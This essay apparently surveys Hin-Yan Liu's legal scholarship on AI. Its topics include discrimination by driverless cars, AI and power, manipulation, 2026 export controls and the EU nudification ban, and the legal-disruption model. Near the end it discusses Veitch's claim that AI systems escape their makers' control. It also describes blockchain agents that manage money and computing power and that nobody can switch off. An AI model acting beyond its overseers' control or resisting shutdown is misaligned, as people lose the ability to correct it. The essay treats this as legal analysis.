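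The next type comes from repetition. Human drivers react separately and differently, but a manufacturer can install one rule in every car it sells. Liu uses another of Lin's cases, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car programmed to minimise harm would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive.

An example with invented numbers shows how separate accidents become a pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 such crashes a year, and that 25 per cent of the riders hit with helmets die, compared with 40 per cent of those hit without. Human drivers, swerving more or less at random, hit 500 of each. Then 325 riders die, of whom 125 wore helmets. If every car follows the harm-minimising rule, all 1,000 hit the rider with the helmet, and 250 die. The rule saves 75 lives, and each car's choice is easy to defend. But no rider without a helmet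 is hit, and deaths double among those who took the trouble to protect themselves.

Liu points out that this could happen even if manufacturers shared no code, because learning systems with similar goals and constraints may arrive at similar behaviour independently.

He then imagines the pattern becoming deliberate. A manufacturer might issue an "immunity device", a transmitter that makes cars steer away from whoever carries it. The first devices might go to people society especially wants to protect, such as great scientists. But the car still has to go somewhere, so each device moves the danger to someone else. Soon people would want a higher rank of protection than their neighbours, and companies might sell the ranks, or a state might award them for good behaviour. Liu admits that parts of this look outlandish, but he thinks the change could be hard to notice if it came in small steps.

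The last type of discrimination is physical. Cities that rebuild their streets for autonomous vehicles might exclude pedestrians, much as Copenhagen's driverless metro keeps people off its tracks. Liu compares this with American jaywalking laws, which the growing car industry encouraged in the 1920s. He also cites the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep out buses and the poor and black passengers who used them. The bridge story is weaker than Liu suggests, since the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the parkways banned buses anyway. Liu's broader worry doesn't depend on the bridges, because roads outlast the politicians who order them, and a city that cleared its streets for cars would also remove a place where people ordinarily protest.

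### Whether courts could see the pattern

Liu doubts that courts could do much about this kind of discrimination. A victim sues over one crash, in which the car's choice may look reasonable. Discrimination claims can also fail for lack of intent, which software does not have. Companies may also keep their code secret. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a defendant received a six-year prison sentence based partly on a risk score he could not inspect, because the formula was a trade secret. In 2017 Liu described unrecognised patterns of harm as a second level of responsibility gap, beyond the question of who is responsible for a single crash.

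Liu is too pessimistic about the law here. European Union equality law recognises discrimination by effect, and since 1989 the UN Human Rights Committee has read the treaty Liu discusses, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as covering effects as well as purposes. A rule that regularly endangered older people might therefore be open to challenge. Liu's argument is stronger for helmets, because equality law does not normally protect people for wearing one. A fleet of driverless cars might also be easier to investigate than human drivers, since one rule could explain thousands of crashes and a regulator could demand to see it.

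In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends trolley cases by rejecting four arguments that they have little or no relevance. This need not conflict with Liu's main complaint that people judge the cases one at a time.

Liu's remedies include consulting pedestrians as well as drivers, varying the software, banning deliberate ranking systems and adding randomness. But cars that chose at random would restore the even split between motorcyclists, and 75 more motorcyclists would die. Liu also warns that the cars might still converge on some other pattern. His 2017 proposal is more promising. It would require those who profit from the cars or ride in them to justify the risks they impose on others, whether or not they directly caused a particular crash. A regulator could enforce that duty using fleet-wide figures, before any victim had to sue.

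### From human rights to manipulation

Liu's *The Digital Disruption of Human Rights Foundations* (2019) extends the concern with systems to digital technology in general. Lawyers had mostly discussed the internet as a threat to privacy or free expression. Liu suggests that some human rights violations may instead be "normal" accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly linked systems will eventually produce. He also describes digital networks as channels for power, coercion and manipulation. These two ideas are in tension because manipulation, unlike an accident, is usually someone's doing.

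In *AI Challenges and the Inadequacy of Human Rights Protections*, Liu argues that the familiar human rights problems are perhaps the easiest, since the human rights system already recognises them, and that problems nobody has yet identified are more pernicious. The second claim is hard to test because those problems are still unknown, but the helmet rule gives some idea of what one might look like.

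Manipulation has since become one of Liu's main subjects. His University of Copenhagen profile describes him as "increasingly alarmed" about growing capabilities to influence minds, and lists cognitive liberty, roughly the freedom to control one's own thinking, among his interests. *Influence, Immersion, Intensity, Integration, Interaction* (Liu and Sobocki, 2026), which an Iranian journal published in translation, argues that law too often treats AI as a separate, artificial thing. It proposes also examining relationships between people and AI, including influence over behaviour and feedback loops that make it hard to tell what caused what.

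In one study they cite, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) changed the mix of emotional posts that nearly 700,000 Facebook users saw for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the difference was only about one word in a thousand. This is weak evidence that a company can control anyone's mind, but a tiny effect across a billion people could matter in a close election.

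Manipulation is the clearest case of what Lukes describes as power that shapes desires, and it raises the same problem of knowing what people's real interests are. A right to cognitive liberty would need a way to tell manipulation from persuasion. Secrecy is a workable partial test, because a judge can ask whether people knew about the influence without deciding what they truly wanted.

### Does power unify the field?

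Liu claims that treating AI's core challenges as problems of power would unify responses that had diverged, and would protect people from "technological dazzle". The idea connects problems that different specialists handle, because the helmet rule, the secret risk score and the altered news feed all leave people subject to decisions they cannot easily see or contest. It also gives a regulator a reason to examine the whole fleet as well as the single crash.

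Calling the helmet rule an exercise of power does not settle whether saving 75 lives justifies it, or what the regulator should do next. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, cites Liu among the scholars who turned attention to power, but asks what normative lessons follow from their analyses. Traffic lights are also an exercise of power over drivers, and few drivers object. The regulator therefore needs a theory of when power is justified. Perhaps it is justified when the people subject to it can learn the rule, challenge it and remove whoever made it. That theory would cover a wrong risk score, which an appeal can correct, but not everything Liu includes, because no appeal can reverse an extinction.

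Liu's framing also leaves open whether the power belongs to AI or to its owners, which matters to a regulator deciding whom to act against. Lukes argues that saying someone exercises power assumes that they could have acted differently. By that test, the power in the helmet case is the manufacturer's, because the manufacturer could choose another rule and the car could not. The answer is less clear if the car learned a pattern that nobody chose or noticed.

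*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a post on the blog Governing Transformative AI, focuses on the governments and companies that gain an advantage from AI. According to the post, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Bahrami (2025), however, argues in *AIgemony* that AI's dominance is unstable and does not automatically benefit the ruling elite.

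Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They count a system as an actor if others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or legal persons. They trace how economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power flows among the four actors, and propose checks and balances modelled on constitutions.

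Their scheme is more useful to a regulator than Liu's levels because it describes how power operates and proposes institutions to restrain it. But it can also obscure the owner's role. For example, they describe a bank that freezes an account in response to a fraud detection system as one actor responding to another. If the bank chose the system, set its threshold and can replace it, the bank can use this description as an excuse. Unlike a corporation, the software has no assets from which to pay damages for harm it causes.

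Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues have a good reply, which is that organisations rebuild their procedures around AI until removing it becomes very disruptive. This suggests a way to separate the two kinds of power. The more disruptive it would be for an owner to change or remove a system, the less sense it makes to treat the system's power as simply the owner's.

### The June 2026 export controls

Liu's pessimism is partly a method. In a 2024 interview with the University of Copenhagen, he compared his work to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. He said it would be great if he were wrong and the system worked.

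In June 2026 one system did work, at least in the sense that a government restrained a powerful AI company. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) discusses the case.

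This is strong evidence against the view that AI has already escaped legal control. Officials used an existing kind of legal power to stop a leading company from offering its best products, even if they felt inferior to the machines. They acted against the company, which suggests that power still lay mainly with the AI's owner. This kind of control has a technical limit, though, because no company can recall a model that people have already downloaded and can run themselves.

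The case also raises the question of who checks the government. Export controls are mainly meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of the wrong foreign hands, and they give officials wide discretion. The main American statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedures for judicial review of government agencies. An executive order from the same month had called for a "voluntary framework" for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November 2026, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" that officials would not disclose details.

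The government therefore checked a company through a process that the public could not easily inspect or contest. Liu makes the same complaint about the secret risk score. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal would still let the government stop a dangerous model, while giving companies and the public a better way to challenge the government's decisions.

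## Legal disruption as a model of what AI does to law, from 2020

The American officials who made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 used a law written mainly to control exports of sensitive goods. Old laws often govern new technology in this way, and sometimes they are inadequate. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (Liu, Maas and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general model of what happens in those cases. The other co-authors are John Danaher, Luisa Scarcella, Michaela Lexer and Léonard Van Rompaey. The University of Copenhagen's record of the article lists 45 Scopus citations, nearly three times as many as for "Governing Boring Apocalypses".

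They reserve the term legal disruption for changes that upset a legal system's basic assumptions or the way it works, which excludes a gadget that raises a routine question about contracts. Private military companies qualify, so the term covers the subject of Liu's doctorate as well as AI.

In the model, law adapts, gives way to automation or other means of control, or fails. These three outcomes come from Maas's *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), an article on the international legal order. The 2020 article applies them to law in general and adds an account of how disruption begins.

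### Why not regulate one application at a time?

Lawyers usually treat AI as a series of separate products, such as weapons, cars or fake videos, and write rules for each. Liu and colleagues compare this to a game of whack-a-mole. They complain that attention goes to whatever looks most alarming, which may not be what matters most. Lawyers also duplicate work. Specialists in weapons and specialists in cars both have to settle who is responsible when a machine's decision kills someone, but each group tries to fit the machine into its own rules, and neither learns much about what AI does to law in general.

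Specialists also tend to focus on immediate questions, such as who pays for damage, and leave indirect effects for later. A rule for one product depends on that product staying the same. Early detectors of fake videos, for example, looked for faces that didn't blink, but within months the fakes included blinking.

These are good reasons for specialists to talk to each other, but they don't show that one set of rules would be better. The authors hope for a more consistent approach across cars, weapons and trading software. But traffic law is meant to prevent every death, while the law of war permits some deliberate killing, so the same question about responsibility may deserve a different answer in each.

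### Earlier disputes over the internet and robots

In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued that a separate law of cyberspace made no more sense than a "law of the horse", a collection of every legal rule that happened to involve horses. He thought lawyers should study general rules instead. Lawrence Lessig replied that lawyers could learn a general lesson from studying the internet, that law is only one way to control behaviour. Social norms, markets and architecture, which online means computer code, also control it.

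The argument resumed in 2015, this time over robots. Ryan Calo wanted lawyers to identify the essential qualities of robots: they have bodies, they behave in ways nobody exactly programmed, and people respond to them as something between a thing and a person. Jack Balkin answered that such lists go out of date, because a technology's legal effects depend on how people use it. A scholar in 1991 might have thought the internet was essentially a means of anonymous communication across borders, but by 1999 the main legal worries were filtering and surveillance. Liu and colleagues agree with Balkin, but object that he offers no way to rank the problems he finds.

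### How disruption begins

The model starts with the concept of an affordance, a possibility for action that an object or environment offers someone. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term and held that an affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it. Liu and colleagues describe three obstacles that can keep people from acting on one. The means may not have been invented yet. The means may exist, but nobody may have noticed what they allow, as with an undiscovered security flaw. Or people may know what they could do but choose not to act, usually because they think the action is wrong or dangerous.

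Removing any of these obstacles can lead to a disruptive moment, when people in the legal system see the new behaviour as a problem that its rules cannot handle. In 2019, for instance, two American writers proposed connecting AI to the control of US nuclear forces. Liu and colleagues treat this as a use that people have already invented and recognised, so only reluctance prevents it. If a state overcame its reluctance, lawyers would face new problems without any new invention.

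This is the most useful part of the model. A regulator who watches only laboratories will miss new uses for old tools, which can cause the most sudden disruptions. The same invention may disrupt the law several times, years apart.

Disruption can also start inside the legal system. If the police adopt facial recognition to enforce existing criminal law, and it then changes how people behave in public, the disruption is intrinsic. The disruption from driverless cars is extrinsic, because companies build them for reasons other than improving the highway code.

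### Development, displacement and destruction

| Outcome | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | New gap | No treaty deals with AI that tracks a rival's nuclear submarines |
| Development | Uncertainty | Courts cannot tell whether to treat an AI system as an agent or an object |
| Development | Wrong scope | A loophole in US company law may let an AI system control a company |
| Development | Obsolescence | A right to work loses its basis if machines do most jobs |
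| Displacement | Automation | Cameras and facial recognition find and fine traffic offenders |
| Displacement | Replacement | Software removes an option, so nobody needs to forbid it |
| Destruction | Erosion | States see the need for rules on cyberwar but cannot agree on any |
| Destruction | Decline | People wear printed patterns that hide them from automated surveillance |

In the development rows, each problem is a reason for lawmakers or courts to adapt the law. But neglect, lobbying or deadlock can leave the old law in place, and the authors expect the strain to grow if the disruption is real. Sometimes the law needs no change. They cite Lyria Bennett Moses, who pointed out that nobody wants to clarify traffic law just because cars have electric windows.

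A law can also become obsolete because it costs too much to enforce. New York's police worried about this in 2019, when they demanded that Google's Waze app stop showing drivers where drink-driving checkpoints were.

Automation can greatly change the law's effect even when the written law stays the same. Suppose the fine for speeding is €200 and the police catch one offence in a hundred. A driver who speeds a hundred times a year can expect to pay €200. If cameras catch every offence, the same driver owes €20,000. Liu and colleagues cite researchers who warn that lawmakers often draft rules assuming lenient enforcement.

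Replacement goes further, as when a car that cannot exceed the speed limit leaves its driver with no rule to break and no fine to contest. Road deaths might fall, but the driver would lose the chance to tell a judge that the limit was wrong or that the journey was an emergency. This loss connects the model to Liu's work on power. Maas thought in 2019 that displacement was unlikely in international law, and returned to the question in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (2021).

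The word "destruction" is too strong for some of what it covers. Liu and colleagues describe a slow erosion resembling American Prohibition, in which a government rushes through a ban, people ignore it, and the government relaxes the rules until they merely reflect public opinion. But a legislature that drops an unpopular ban may be doing its job. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether the ban was worth keeping, which the model doesn't settle. Decline, a general loss of the law's authority, is even more speculative. The authors concede that new technology seems mostly to strengthen states' surveillance powers.

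All three outcomes can occur at once. Drones, for example, create a need for rules on privacy and no-fly zones, give the police a new means of surveillance, and help gangs smuggle drugs.

### Deepfakes from 2019 to 2026

Nearly every part of the model can apply to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. People had long wanted to forge pictures of one another, and in 2017 new techniques made convincing forgeries much easier. People later noticed a different affordance, which required no further invention. If any recording might be fake, someone caught misbehaving on a real one can deny it. "Nudification" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, then made it easy for anyone without scruples to abuse the technique.

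Lawmakers responded first with development. In the summer of 2019, Virginia extended its law on non-consensual pornography, which had been too narrow, to cover deepfakes. California restricted deceptive election videos that autumn, and China introduced its own rules. Liu and colleagues criticise these laws for focusing on the most vivid cases. Crude editing can also deceive people, and fake text may be more useful to propagandists. The authors suspect the greater danger is that people will stop believing genuine recordings.

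That criticism is fair to California's law but hardly fair to Virginia's. A woman whose face appears in forged pornography suffers the same harm whether or not the public trusts video in general, and a narrow law can address that harm without solving the wider problem.

The European Union acted later. According to Euronews (2026), it had treated deepfakes mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law specifically prohibited nudification. In May, the European Commission announced an agreement on a ban (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026), which began to apply on 2 December (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

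The ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems sold to make such material and to systems sold without reasonable safeguards against making it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Using a system to make such material is also illegal. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

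In the model's terms, this is development, because legislators wrote a new rule, but it is also a step towards displacement. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that the safeguards include safe prompt design and abuse detection. If an image generator blocks the request, its user never gets the chance to break the law. This is Lessig's control by architecture, except that the law requires it, so the line between development and displacement is less sharp than in the model.

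Whether the ban becomes a case of erosion depends on enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day into the ban is too early to judge, since regulators have to investigate before they can fine anyone. If the same sites were still open a year later and nobody had paid a fine, it would be fair to call that erosion. As with the export controls, the ban will be harder to enforce against downloaded models.

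Obsolescence and decline remain possible. Some laws could become too expensive to enforce if courts had to authenticate every video. If nobody believed a government's genuine footage, the government would lose some of the authority that law depends on.

### Does the EU's AI Act meet the complaint?

The ban belongs to the EU's AI Act, which covers AI across many sectors, and part of the Act is what Liu and colleagues were asking for. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes duties that took effect on 2 August. Chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must carry labels. AI-generated content also needs machine-readable marks, though providers of older systems had until 2 December to add them. These duties apply to both forged speeches and forged advertisements.

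The nudification ban, however, targets one notorious use, which is the kind of lawmaking the authors object to. The EU was still right to add it, because deepfakes can both deceive the public and degrade the people they show, and one rule is unlikely to deal with both harms. A fake nude with a label still humiliates the person it depicts, and a ban on fake nudes does nothing about forged speeches.

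The general law did help, because legislators could add the ban to an Act that already had regulators and a scale of fines. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the Commission proposed the amending package on 19 November 2025, so the ban applied little more than a year later. Being able to make quick, specific repairs may be a better argument for a general AI law than consistency is. But the same amendment delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by as much as 16 months, so a general law also lets lawmakers postpone protection in many fields at once.

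The Act therefore deals better with fragmented rules than with the deeper complaint of Liu and colleagues, who want lawyers to ask what happens when the law's assumptions fail. Its ban relies largely on one such assumption, that every AI system has a provider who can make it safe.

### Does law usually adapt?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't show which outcome will follow a disruptive moment, or what makes one outcome more likely than another. It could not have helped Virginia's legislators predict in 2019 whether their ban would work. It also offers no reliable way to identify a disruptive moment as it happens. A lawyer can wait until the legal system recognises the problem, but people may have suffered serious harm by then. Or the lawyer can declare a disruption that officials haven't noticed, and risk being wrong.

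As examples of past mistakes by lawyers, the article cites a treaty that scholars proposed in the 1960s for the centre of the Earth and proposals in the 1970s to regulate weather control.

Such false alarms support the objection that existing law usually adapts. Courts extend old rules case by case, and legislatures can create new categories. For example, when digital telephone networks made wiretapping harder, the US government required telephone companies to build networks that it could tap.

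The authors agree that law could in principle absorb almost any change that people can put into words, but claim that precedent, politics and vested interests often prevent it. Early treaties on naval warfare, for instance, assumed that warships had room for the survivors of the ships they sank. Submarines didn't, and the treaties fell out of use. Maas similarly thinks international law could accommodate many of AI's effects, but he expects the gaps to be hard to fill in practice, partly because AI may give powerful states less reason to comply.

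Liu's approach makes it harder to tell how often law adapts, because it drops an issue once lawyers have settled it. The University of Copenhagen's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, the description of a course Liu taught in 2019 and 2020, presents this as an advantage: "What loses controversy also loses interest for us." But a researcher who drops every solved problem is left mostly with failures, and may conclude that law copes worse than it does.

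### Can AI escape the law altogether?

Veitch goes much further than Liu. In his account, companies first develop AI lawfully, or through loopholes, in the hope of large returns. When they copy text from the internet to train a model, a court can still call the copying legal or illegal. The trained system then reasons and acts in ways its makers no longer control. It isn't a legal person, and punishment cannot deter it. Veitch calls the result "a-legality", borrowing Hans Lindahl's term for conduct the law can classify as neither legal nor illegal.

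His most striking example is software agents that run on blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls. Such agents could manage money and computing power by themselves. Veitch thinks authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies.

Veitch's argument too quickly extends a point about the machine to the people around it. A dangerous dog cannot understand the law either, but a court can hold its owner liable and have the dog destroyed. Similarly, the EU's ban applies to whoever sells or uses a nudification system, and nobody has to decide whether the software did wrong. The argument is stronger for the blockchain agents, provided they really have no owner and nobody can switch them off. In Liu's model, these agents would belong under decline.

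Liu has come close to this view. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2022), the University of Hong Kong Law and Technology Centre's announcement of an online talk he gave, warns that if AI applications are really networks or complex systems, "legal thinking is more or less locked out". But it adds that there are other ways of regulating, which bring both opportunities and dangers because they can get around legal safeguards. Veitch expects states to lose control of AI, whereas Liu leaves open the possibility that they will keep it by means other than law.

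### Solving problems and finding them

In *Solving for X?* (2021), Liu and Maas turn to how researchers should study AI's effects on law. They argue that most work on governing AI tries to solve problems that are already defined. They consider this work necessary but insufficient because the definitions may be wrong or incomplete, so other researchers should look for problems nobody has defined yet.

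They distinguish four levels of governance, from lowest to highest: business as usual, puzzle-solving, "disruptor-finding" and charting the long-term course of society. With deepfakes, business as usual might mean suing a forger under existing defamation law, and puzzle-solving would mean drafting a ban. A researcher looking for disruptors might ask whether courts can keep relying on video evidence. At the highest level, the question would be where a society is heading if nobody trusts recordings, and whether it can still change course.

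The University of Copenhagen group behind the *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption Research Group* page, which lists Liu as the contact, takes the idea further. It does not see AI as a problem to solve, or even as a potential target of regulation. That approach may suit a university, but a regulator with a small staff eventually has to stop studying AI and decide what to fix first.

The legal disruption model partly filters problems, since a problem qualifies only if it upsets the basic assumptions or working of a legal system. But this measures a technology's effect on law, which can differ greatly from its effect on people. Nudification does serious harm but upsets few legal assumptions, because sexual abuse and forgery are familiar wrongs.

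Liu's current book project starts from the purpose of regulation. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Why Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) records a Monograph Fellowship of 846,891 Danish kroner for it, but gives no publication date. According to the summary, people racing to regulate AI have lost sight of why it needs regulation, and the book will explore "the good worlds we can build with AI". An account of those worlds would give regulators a way to tell the disruptions they should resist from those they should welcome, which the 2020 model lacks.
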